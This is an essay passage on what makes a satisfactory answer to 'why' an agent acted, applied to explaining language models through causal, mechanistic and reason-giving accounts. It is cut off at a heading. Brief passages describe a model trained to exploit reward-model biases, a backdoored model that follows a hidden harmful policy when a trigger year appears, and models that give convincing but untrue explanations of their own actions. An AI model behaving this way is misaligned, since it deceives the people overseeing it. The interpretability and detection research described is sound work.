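# What counts as a satisfactory answer to "why" an agent acted, and what this means for explaining AI systems

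## What a "why" question asks for

Philosophers of science, philosophers of action and psychologists study explanation, as do computer scientists in the field of explainable AI. Many philosophers treat an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. Several quite different answers to why an agent did something can all be true, and people who disagree about which one really explains the act may be asking different questions.

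Suppose a writer drafts a letter to her brother, shows it to a friend, rereads it and strikes out the last line. Later she asks a language model to edit the original draft, and it strikes out the same line. There are several answers to why the writer struck it out. Her friend had remarked that the letter seemed to end twice. Motor neurons fired and the muscles of her hand contracted. She believed that the line would hurt her brother. The line also broke the rhythm, because it stopped short after several long, even sentences.

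The friend's remark answers someone who wants to know what led to the deletion. It gives a causal explanation, which cites something that would have changed the outcome had it been different. Without the remark, she would have posted the letter as it stood. The motor neurons are part of the answer to how her hand came to move. A full answer would be a mechanistic explanation, which shows how the organised activity of a system's parts produces its behaviour. Someone who asks what she had in mind wants a reason-giving explanation, which cites the consideration she acted on, in this case her belief about her brother. The rhythm answers a reader who looks at the page and asks what was wrong with the line where it stood. This is an aesthetic explanation, which makes a choice intelligible by showing how it fits with what surrounds it. These answers don't compete, because each describes a different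 part of what happened. The remark sent her back to the page, where she saw what the line would do and heard how it sounded. She then decided to delete it, and her motor neurons moved her hand.

Asking the same question about the model requires knowing what a model is. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, or artificial neurons, with adjustable numbers called weights that set how strongly the units affect one another. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues define a deep neural network as one whose units form several hidden layers and whose weights result from training on data. During training, a program repeatedly measures the network's error on examples and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. A language model is a large network that developers have trained to predict the next piece of a text, and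 then trained further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions. Many models write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a task, for example by running programs or editing files. Nobody writes a rule like "delete hurtful endings" into the network. Its developers can read every weight and the activity of every unit and still not know why the model deleted the line.

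### Topic, contrast and relevance

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argued that three things make a why-question definite, and wrote the question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. The topic, P, is the fact to be explained. In "Why did the writer strike out the last line?", the topic is that she struck it out. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, for instance that she struck the line out, left it in or reworded it. The relevance relation, R, determines what sort of thing can count as a reason, such as events leading up to the act, or motives. The same words can express many such triples, and context determines which one is meant.

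A direct answer then has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it asserts that P is true, that the other members of X are false and that A is true. "Because" adds only that A bears the relation R to the topic and its contrasts. Van Fraassen gives the example of being woken at seven by a milkman's clatter. If asked what led to his getting up, he can say "because the milkman woke me". If asked for his motive, he has to say that he had no particular reason and got up from habit. The clatter still woke him, but it does not bear the relation that the second question requires. Similarly, a report on the writer's motor neurons does not answer someone who asked for her reason.

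Some why-questions call for a correction instead of an answer because they presuppose something false. A why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives in its contrast class are false, and that at least one relevant answer is true. For example, if the writer struck out both the first and last lines, nobody can say why she struck out the last line rather than the first.

Van Fraassen was less confident in his account of how to grade answers. He asks how probable an answer is given what the parties already accept, how far it favours the fact being explained over the alternatives, and how it compares with other available answers. An answer can favour a fact while making it slightly less probable, if it makes the alternatives much less probable. In his numerical example, ten outcomes start with a probability of 0.099 each. The answer lowers the probability of the actual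 outcome to 0.090 and that of each of the other nine to below 0.001.

He uses screening off to compare answers. One fact screens off another if, once we know the first, the second makes no further difference to the probability of the topic. Suppose each department at a university admits men and women at about the same rate, but the university admits women at a lower rate overall because they tend to apply to departments with lower admission rates. The fact that Janet applied to the history department then screens off the fact that she is a woman, so it is the more telling answer to why the university turned her down.

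He adds that a fact counts against an answer in this way only if it also answers the same question. In the letter example, once the motor neurons have fired, the writer's hand will move whatever she believes, so the firing screens off the belief. But the firing doesn't answer someone who asked for her reason, so it doesn't make the belief a worse answer to that question.

*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues against the view that the truth of an explanatory sentence depends on a relevance relation and a contrast that context selects. If that is right, all four answers about the letter may be true explanations whoever asks, and context determines only which of them is worth giving. The practical result is much the same, because a true explanation is still unsatisfactory if it doesn't answer the question the person asked.

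### How a true answer can miss the contrast

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used a story about Willie Sutton, an American bank robber of the 1920s and 1930s. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton says that's where the money is. *50 words for snow 7* (2017), which calls the story apocryphal, points out that the priest wants to know why Sutton robs instead of making an honest living, while Sutton explains why he robs banks instead of corner stores. *Doing Things for Reasons* finds two possible jokes here, that the reply explains almost nothing or that it is so good the question looks stupid. The first joke fits the priest's contrast, and the second fits Sutton's.

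*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to one another, includes the example of Elizabeth, who opened the door because she was hot. That is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was also a reason to do that. An answer misses the contrast when it supports the fact and the alternative equally well. By this test, the writer's belief that the line would hurt explains why she did not leave it in, but not why she struck it out instead of softening it. The rhythm explains that choice better, since a kinder line of the same length would have ended just as abruptly. In the model's case, the user's request for a shorter letter might explain why it cut something, but not why it cut this line.

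Most of the writers Miller surveys hold that every why-question has a contrast, stated or not. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he also discusses, think that some questions come from plain curiosity about a fact and call for an unbroken causal chain leading up to it. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* takes the opposite view, that even the bare "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be reworded as a contrast with no apparent change of meaning. In either case, stating the contrast makes the question easier to answer. One can explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" by mentioning only the six legs, but explaining why it chose "beetle" at all means covering the eyes and wings too.

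### Describing, predicting and justifying

"She drew a single stroke through nine words in blue ink" describes what the writer did but explains nothing to most people who ask why. According to van Fraassen, a description becomes an explanation when it answers a why-question that someone has raised, and it needs no special ingredient beyond that. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) makes a similar point about a walk in the park, which is just something you did today until somebody asks why your shoes are muddy. In the same way, the single stroke would be an explanation if someone asked why the brother could still read the line.

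Predicting an action is also different from explaining it. A friend who has noticed that this writer always cuts her last lines can predict the next cut without knowing why she makes it. Similarly, deep neural networks can predict how neurons in the visual system will respond to new images much better than traditional models can, but Colaço and colleagues point out that this success does not settle whether the networks explain how the visual system works. Making a fact less surprising is not enough to explain it either. Harding and colleagues borrow the philosopher Wesley Salmon's case of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knew about the pills but little about biology would find the outcome less surprising, even though the pills had nothing to do with it.

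A justification, in Miller's usage, shows why a decision is good, and need not describe how anyone reached it. Cutting the line may have been kind even if the writer had cut it only for the rhythm. This difference is easy to overlook with a language model, because the model can write an excellent defence of an edit even if nothing in the defence influenced the edit.

### Explanation as help to a listener

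Van Fraassen says little about which relevance relations are legitimate, and critics have objected that with an odd enough relation, anything would explain anything. Harding and colleagues use causation as the relation, so that "because" introduces an actual cause of the fact. On their account, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener achieve his goals.

In the paper's opening example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she was just in Rome. Bob knows that she could have tanned in Rome if it was sunny there, or in some other way, such as at a tanning salon. Five combinations of the three factors (Rome, sun, salon) would have produced the tan. Being in Rome is a cause in only two of them, and it was sunny in both, so Bob can infer from her answer that it was sunny. Her answer would be poor if he already knew that it had rained in Rome all week.

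They measure the goodness of an answer by subtraction:

*goodness = the listener's expected reward after hearing the answer − his expected reward without it*

A second example shows how this differs from measuring how much information an answer gives. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but he thinks it equally likely that fires are caused by thatch alone, by drought alone, only by the two together, or that either one is enough. In fact the fire needed both. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" each eliminate one possibility, so they are equally informative. Under Harding and colleagues' payoffs, replacing the roof is worth 0 to Bob. Keeping it has an expected value of −1 after he hears about the thatch, but only −1/3 after he hears about the drought. Their model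 assumes people are more likely to pick the better option when the difference in value is larger, so the answer about the thatch helps Bob more.

Speakers often don't know what a listener will do with an answer. For these cases, Harding and colleagues imagine a "manipulation game" in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores a point whenever changing it would alter whether the fact being explained holds. They average the score over the circumstances that might have occurred, weighted by probability. An answer that raises the score gives the listener some control. The game also predicts a pattern that psychologists have found in experiments. When an outcome needs two factors together, people tend to cite the rarer one, which is the better factor to change because the more common one will usually be in place already. When either factor is enough, they tend to cite the more common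 one.

The account gives a sensible reading of an example van Fraassen took from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. A physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake block and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen took such cases to show that the relation between an explanation and its topic varies with context. Harding and colleagues reply that all four cite parts of one causal story, each choosing the part their audience can use. Some of the answers about the letter also differ in this way. A friend who wonders whether to comment on the writer's next draft should hear about the remark. A developer who wants the model to leave endings alone needs to know which words in the instruction, if any, made the difference.

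The reply works for the road death because all four experts cite causes. But Harding and colleagues assume that why-questions are requests for causal information, and some seem not to be. Van Fraassen notes that one can answer "Why does the blood circulate?" by saying that the heart pumps it, or by saying that it brings oxygen to the tissues. Miller reports a related distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them round for a purpose. A defender of the causal view can account for the ball bearings too, since the designers' purpose helped cause their shape.

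The line's rhythm is harder for the theory to account for. The writer might have kept the line if it had run on evenly, and to that extent the rhythm was a cause of the deletion. But a reader who asks what is wrong with the line may have no interest in the writer's history. He wants to hear the line against the sentences before it, and more facts about what would have changed the outcome will not give him that. Harding and colleagues offer their theory as an account of causal explanation, and the objection does not refute that account. It shows that the theory does not cover everything people ask for with the word "why".

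### Two senses of "satisfactory"

An answer satisfies a why-question if it is true, addresses the contrast the asker intended, and is of the kind the asker wanted. An answer can also satisfy a person, who is then content and stops asking. Either can happen without the other. The brother who asks why his sister crossed out the line might hear her actual reason and feel no better. The priest might have been content with Sutton's reply if he hadn't noticed that it answered a different question. Goodness as Harding and colleagues measure it is closer to satisfying the question, because it depends on how well the listener does afterwards, not on how he feels.

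An AI system can be deliberately designed to give explanations that are convincing but not true. Miller observes that if an explanation is meant to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing account may work better than the true cause. Training on people's ratings can also favor convincing explanations over true ones, even if nobody intends it, because a rater who cannot check what produced an edit can only judge whether the model's explanation of it is convincing.

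## Answers that cite causes and answers that cite mechanisms

One way to test an explanation is to change the factor it cites and see whether the outcome changes. The philosopher James Woodward based his theory of causal explanation, interventionism, on this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with other relevant factors held fixed. A causal explanation cites such factors, so anyone who has one can also say what would have happened if those factors had been different.

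An "intervention" in the strict sense used here must set X independently of whatever normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and not coincide with some other cause of Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Low air pressure normally causes both the needle's fall and the storm, and the push makes the needle's position independent of the pressure.

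Take the language model that struck out the last line of the writer's letter. A developer can run the same edit again and again, changing one thing each time. Suppose she gets these results:

| What the developer changes | What the model cuts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The last line |
| The user asks for corrected spelling instead of a shorter letter | Nothing |
| The last line is kind, but just as abrupt | The last line |
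| The last line is just as hurtful, but runs on evenly | A sentence in the second paragraph |
| The brother has a different name | The last line |

The request for a shorter letter and the line's abrupt rhythm are both causes of the cut, but they explain different contrasts. Without the request, the model cuts nothing, so the request explains why it cut something rather than nothing. When the line runs on evenly, the model still shortens the letter but cuts somewhere else, so the rhythm explains why it cut this line rather than another. The line's hurtfulness made no difference to what the model cut.

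Changing only one factor can miss a cause. Suppose the last line had an abrupt rhythm and also repeated an earlier phrase, and either fault was enough to make the model cut it. If an investigator fixed only the rhythm, the model would still cut the line. Woodward deals with such cases by allowing the investigator to hold other factors at values they did not actually have. If she first removed the repetition and then fixed the rhythm, the model would keep the line.

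Nobody can rerun the writer's evening without her friend's remark, but neural networks are much easier to experiment on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe a network exactly, change any part of it as precisely as they like and repeat any experiment perfectly. Chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, so the developer would have to fix the random choices or compare probabilities over many runs.

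### What set it off and what built it

When a room gets cold, a thermostat switches on the furnace. The drop in temperature explains why the furnace came on at that moment, while the electrician's wiring explains why a drop in temperature switches on the furnace rather than opening the garage door. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), called the temperature drop a triggering cause and the wiring a structuring cause. He wanted the distinction to show how an agent's reasons can be causes, which philosophers still dispute, but it applies just as well to machines.

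For a language model, the prompt is the triggering cause and training is the main structuring cause. Both pass Woodward's test, since a different prompt or different training could have led to a different edit. Whether something is a triggering or a structuring cause depends on which event one wants to explain. If a user begins a conversation by asking the model to keep every letter under a page, that instruction triggers the first reply but acts more like a structuring cause of the later ones.

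"Because it was trained to" cites a structuring cause. It is a reasonable answer to someone who asks why this model edits letters when the same network produced gibberish before training, but it does not explain why the model cut this line today. It also applies to nearly everything a trained model does, including things its developers never intended, so it rarely distinguishes one behaviour from another.

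Even a literally true answer can leave a lot unexplained. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines a model that researchers deliberately trained to satisfy known biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One habit they trained into it was adding chocolate to recipes, even where it does not belong. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

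Training could have produced that answer by giving the model a general representation of what reward models favour, which then led to chocolate, or by linking recipes directly to chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues found both. The direct links were stronger, but suppressing the general representation still changed the answer to "vegetables". The difference matters in practice because a direct link from recipes to chocolate would affect only recipes, whereas this model also acted on biases that its training had never rewarded it for satisfying.

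Researchers can make the answer more specific by asking what a particular stage of training changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes model diffing, which compares two models, such as the same model before and after a stage of training. The survey warns that current methods can misidentify an old representation as new if training has only changed the pattern of activity that carries it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that how training forms mechanisms is less well studied than the mechanisms themselves.

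### How the parts produce the behaviour

To say what training built, one has to describe a mechanism. In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave an influential definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. When the writer moves her hand, for instance, her motor neurons release acetylcholine, a chemical that binds to receptors on the muscle fibres and makes them contract. The neurons, the chemical and the fibres are entities, and releasing, binding and contracting are activities. The organisation matters too, because the chemical would not make the fibres contract if the nerve endings were not right next to them.

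The mechanism of an act is part of the act itself, while its history is the events that led up to it. When the writer made the deletion, her contracting muscles were part of her hand's movement, and the friend's remark was an earlier event. A person can understand either the mechanism or the history without the other. A physiologist, for example, could explain how her hand moved without ever hearing about the friend.

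In a neural network, the activity of a single unit can appear in both causal and mechanistic explanations. A network processes its input in layers, and the activity of a unit in an early layer helps cause the output word. That activity is also part of the larger process of completing the sentence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a phrase for mechanistic explanation, "explaining why by explaining how".

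Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. A part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and if starting or changing that behaviour changes what the part does. For example, damage to a rat's hippocampus makes the rat worse at navigating a maze, and cells in a healthy rat's hippocampus become active when it navigates one. The second half of the test excludes things that the behaviour merely depends on. Stopping the rat's heart would also keep it from finding its way, but the heart beats in much the same way whether the rat is remembering a route or just running.

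Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter object that nobody can change what a whole does without changing what some of its parts do. The second half of the test therefore isn't an intervention in Woodward's strict sense. The objection makes the test harder to use as a definition, but the two kinds of experiment can still provide evidence about which parts matter.

A unit in a network passes the test if switching it off makes the network worse at a task and giving the network the task makes the unit active. A unit can pass without helping to answer the question someone asked. Lindsey and colleagues found that when a model adds two numbers, much of its activity represents only that the prompt is about numbers, or makes the answer more likely to be a number. This activity is necessary, but it does not explain why the answer was 95 rather than 94.

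### From Dallas to Austin

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for mechanisms inside neural networks. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend a procedure that biologists use. Researchers first break a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), then look for the parts that perform each one (localisation). They go back and forth between the two steps, revising their hypotheses as results come in.

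Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

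Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the original using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital. They then drew a graph of how the features influenced one another in producing the answer "Austin", and grouped features with similar meanings. Two paths in the graph led to "Austin", one from Dallas through Texas and the other from "capital" through a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital city.

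The graph described the replacement model, so it was only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the Texas features less active but hardly changed the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features made the features for naming a capital less active but hardly changed the Texas features.

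They then gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Next, they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced Sacramento.

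In the experiments, suppressing the Dallas features made the model name the capitals of other states, while suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give words that were not capitals. Texas therefore explains why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and the features for naming a capital explain why it named a capital at all.

The two steps are only part of the mechanism, because Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside them. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they chose to present are successes, and even there they say they captured only a small fraction of what happened in the model. The replacement model leaves gaps that they cannot interpret. It also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information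 moves from one word to another, without explaining how those patterns arise.

The basic result has held up with a different model and method. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on the open-weight model Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, using its ordinary neurons instead of training a replacement model. They too found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activity. The two-step route is therefore unlikely to be a product of Anthropic's replacement model.

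### Information that is present but not used

The intervention was necessary because finding "Texas" inside the model would not have shown that the model used it. A network small enough to work through by hand shows why. It calculates the price of fruit at a stall where every apple and every orange costs €2, using two hidden units:

*h₁ = apples + oranges*

*h₂ = apples − oranges*

*price = (2 × h₁) + (0 × h₂)*

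Researchers often look for information in a network by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts some property from the network's activity. A probe trained on *h₂* could predict with perfect accuracy whether a customer bought more apples than oranges. Yet *h₂* has no effect on the price, because the network multiplies it by zero.

Activation patching can reveal whether one part of a network affects its output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, then repeats the first run with that part's activity copied from the second. If the output moves towards that of the second run, the part carries information that the network uses.

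| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 apples, 1 orange | 4 | 2 | €8 |
| B: 5 apples, 2 oranges | 7 | 3 | €14 |
| A, with h₂ copied from B | 4 | 3 | €8 |
| A, with h₁ copied from B | 7 | 2 | €14 |

Barez and colleagues give a standard way to score the result:

*recovery = (output of A after patching − output of A) ÷ (output of B − output of A)*

This is (8 − 8) ÷ (14 − 8) = 0 for *h₂* and (14 − 8) ÷ (14 − 8) = 1 for *h₁*. Swapping Texas for California was a similar experiment, except that the researchers set the strength of the California features themselves.

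Another method, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe has found and checks whether the output changes. If *h* is the list of activities and *w* is the direction in which the probe reads the property, the new activity is

*h̃ = h − (h·w ÷ ‖w‖²) w*

In run A, *h* is (4, 2). The probe reads only the second unit, so *w* is (0, 1), and the formula gives (4, 2) − 2 × (0, 1) = (4, 0). The price is still €8.

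Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores the information, because a second copy may produce the same output. Suppose the stall's network has a third unit, *h₃*, that also adds up the fruit, and that the price is twice whichever of *h₁* and *h₃* is larger. Setting *h₁* to zero in run A then leaves the price at €8, because *h₃* is still 4. Copying *h₁* from run B into run A raises the price to €14, but copying it from A into B leaves the price at €14. As with the line with two faults, the remedy is to intervene on both units together.

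Unused information also turns up in real systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that language models encode grammatical properties they do not need for the task they were trained on. It also describes a similar finding about human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

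Probes can still be very useful for detection, when the aim is not to explain. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with a model that behaved normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in its prompt, and then followed a harmful hidden policy. The researchers used pairs of short exchanges in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and the answer was either yes or no. They built a detector from the difference between the model's average activity for the two answers. It scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well it separated triggered from normal behaviour, although none of the exchanges contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The detector gives a good warning of what the model is about to do, but it does not show that the activity it reads causes the model's behaviour.

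### From a part that matters to a mechanism

Patching can show that changing a part affects the behaviour without showing what job the part performs. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. Switching off either a unit that doubles a number or a unit that passes the number on unchanged could make the price wrong. To tell the two units apart, one has to predict how each would affect the intermediate quantities, and then check.

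The rest of the system may also react to the experiment. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which sing badly as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. In language models, the effect can instead understate what the silenced parts contribute. When researchers switch off some of the parts that move information between words, later parts partly compensate, by an amount that varies from one input to another.

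Even a complete list of roles would not describe a mechanism in Machamer, Darden and Craver's sense, because it would leave out how the parts are organised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons on both sides of a region at the front of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. So either side could maintain the activity and restore it in the other, an arrangement that silencing only one side would not have revealed.

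Researchers describe the mechanism behind a behaviour as a circuit, a group of connected parts that together produce it. They test whether a circuit is necessary by disabling it, and whether it is sufficient by disabling everything else. Barez and colleagues write that the circuits found so far typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases, which are often the ones safety researchers care about most.

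Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as valid in mechanistic interpretability:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the neural network itself and not the larger software system around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that are really there and not to convenient fictions.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
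- It is falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would count against it.

The Dallas explanation does well on the last condition, because the model might have kept answering "Austin" after the swap. It does less well on the third, because it has acknowledged gaps. If the third condition is strict, few existing explanations of language models meet it, so it makes more sense as a standard to approach.

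Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require more than the right output. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. To price three apples and an orange in run A, the network adds the two quantities and then doubles the sum. An explanation that says it doubles each quantity before adding also gives €8, and it gives the correct price for every other purchase, but it is wrong about how the network works. Philosophers would call it a how-possibly explanation, one that shows how something could come about. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) use this idea to argue that language models can show how a language might be learned, even though they do not yet show how people actually learn one.

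The first condition limits how much of an AI agent's behavior these explanations can cover, because the language model is only one part of the agent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining the model alone may not be enough to explain what the larger system does. If a program asked the model for five edits of the letter and kept the shortest, the program would be part of the reason the last line disappeared.

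Kästner and Crook think that researchers should aim to understand how a trained network works as a whole. They argue that most methods in explainable AI deal with one decision at a time. Some show which features of an input influenced a particular classification, and others show a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision. These answers may be what the person needs, but even a large collection of them does not show how the network will behave on untried inputs. Testing cannot show this either, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

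One of their examples is CLIP, a network trained to match images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlighted the label as the important part of the image would be correct, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts similar ones with other objects and labels.

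The example supports a more modest conclusion than Kästner and Crook draw. Researchers explained the mistake after learning about one kind of neuron, without understanding CLIP as a whole. The example does show that knowledge of a mechanism can carry over to untested inputs, which is a good reason to look for mechanisms where safety is at stake. A complete account of a large language model is still a long way off. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could very well miss the computation that mattered if it were used to check a model for danger.

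## Answers that give the agent's reasons

Nobody asks for a thermostat's reason once an engineer has explained why it switched on the furnace. But people who ask why a writer struck out her last line usually want her reason, and she would say that the line was going to hurt her brother. Philosophers broadly agree that an answer like hers explains what she did, but since the 1950s they have disagreed about whether it does so by citing a cause.

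### Replies that refuse the question

The British philosopher Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "why?" applies. In this sense of the question, a positive answer gives the agent's reason for acting. The definition threatens to go in a circle, because "reason for acting" needs explaining as much as "intentional" does. A person who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" has also answered a question beginning with "why", but she has given a cause and not a reason. Anscombe therefore pinned down the special sense by describing replies that show the question does not apply:

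- "I was not aware I was doing that." Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines someone spraying a lawn with what he takes to be weed killer. If a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer on it, he can only say that he didn't know it was grass killer.
- "It was involuntary." Anscombe could not take this notion for granted, since it is close to the one she wanted to explain. She started with movements that people notice without having to observe themselves, but whose causes they cannot know in that way, such as the jerk the body sometimes gives on falling asleep.
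- A reply that offers only evidence or a cause. Suppose a woman says she will go for a run, a friend asks why, and she answers that she has gone every Tuesday this year. If she means this only as evidence that she will go, she is predicting her behaviour and has given no reason for running. "Because I was startled" also belongs here.

The question "why?" still applies when someone answers "for no particular reason." Anscombe compared this answer to saying "none" when asked how much money is in your pocket. A man who doodles for no particular reason is still doodling intentionally. Singh concludes that, for Anscombe, people can act intentionally without acting for a reason, although some other readers of Anscombe may disagree.

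The answer "for no particular reason" does not always make sense. If a man hunted out every green book in his house, spread them all on the roof and gave this answer, we would understand his words but not him. Anscombe also argued that if people only ever gave this answer, the question "why?" would not exist, and neither would intentional action. Someone who says "I don't know why I did it" accepts that the question is fair but has no answer to it. Anscombe classed such acts as voluntary rather than intentional.

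A reason can be a goal, but it can also be a past event or a way of seeing the act. "He killed my brother" gives a past event as the reason for a killing, and "out of friendship" presents an act in a certain light. Anscombe thought that revenge differs from being startled because the avenger regards the earlier event as bad and his own act as doing harm in return. The boundary between acting for a reason and merely reacting is not always sharp, since "I put it down because he told me to" might describe a considered decision or something close to a reflex.

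### One act under several descriptions

The same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, in doing so, struck his father unintentionally. So a question about someone's reason for acting has to specify which description of the act it is about.

Anscombe showed how a series of "why?" questions puts the descriptions of an action in order. A man is pumping water into the tank of a house, and he knows the water contains poison. If someone asks why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the tank, and he is filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Each answer gives a new description of what he is doing and his reason for doing it under the previous description. On Anscombe's view, he is performing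 one action with four descriptions, and poisoning the household is the intention with which he does the rest.

Many other descriptions are true of him. His arm casts a shadow, his shoes are wearing out, and his nerve fibres are generating certain substances. If someone asked why he was generating those substances, he would say he wasn't aware that he was, so that description isn't part of the series. This is why the writer's motor neurons don't appear in her reasons, although they fire whenever she moves her pen.

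Suppose the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. On Anscombe's account, he is not poisoning the household intentionally, though he may still be very much to blame. Anscombe thought that other people can check such a statement up to a point. If he is pumping in order to poison the household, he must think that pumping serves his purpose only if it will poison them. So if he learns that the family has moved away and keeps pumping as before, that is some evidence that he really was just doing his job.

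Once the agent has said what is desirable about the thing he wants, for example that it is pleasant, it makes no sense to ask "what for?" again, though he can still be criticized. The poisoner may also have a reason that is not a further goal, such as revenge on the family.

### What favours an act, what the agent acts on and what explains it

The word "reason" has several meanings, which are easier to tell apart when the agent is mistaken. In *Reasons for Action*, Hieronymi (2011) describes Erin, who leaves a room because she wrongly thinks the meeting is over. A *justifying reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an act, and Erin has none. Her *operative reason* is the consideration that she took to count in favour of leaving and acted on, which is that the meeting was over. An *explanatory fact* is a fact that explains why she left. The fact that she thought the meeting was over can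 be one, but her operative reason can't, because it is false.

| | If the meeting is over | If Erin is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying reason | The meeting is over | None |
| Operative reason | The meeting is over | The meeting is over (which is false) |
| Explanatory fact | The meeting is over, or Erin knows that it is | Erin thinks that the meeting is over |

Erin's operative reason was the end of the meeting, not her belief that it had ended. She was not thinking about her own mind, and the end of the meeting was what seemed to her to favour leaving. Hieronymi describes an unusual case in which someone's belief would be the operative reason for leaving, because a congregation has asked everyone who does not share its beliefs to leave. In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, Alvarez (2013) gives a similar example to Erin's, in which someone waters her plants at dusk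 because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. She has to know this fact to act on it, but her reason is the fact about water, not her knowledge of it.

A fact can explain an action without being a reason the agent acted on. The fact that a man is diabetic may explain something he does even if he has never heard of diabetes. Similarly, the friend's remark helps to explain why the writer deleted the line, but her reason for deleting it was not that her friend had spoken.

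Some philosophers don't want to separate what explains an act from what the agent acted on. Jonathan Dancy avoids the separation by holding that Erin left because the meeting was over, even though it wasn't. Hieronymi objects that a falsehood can't explain what actually happened. But she shares Thomas Nagel's related worry that if we explain our acts only by the desires and beliefs that made us move, and leave out that we treated something as a reason, it is unclear that we act for reasons at all.

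### Davidson and the reason that plays no part

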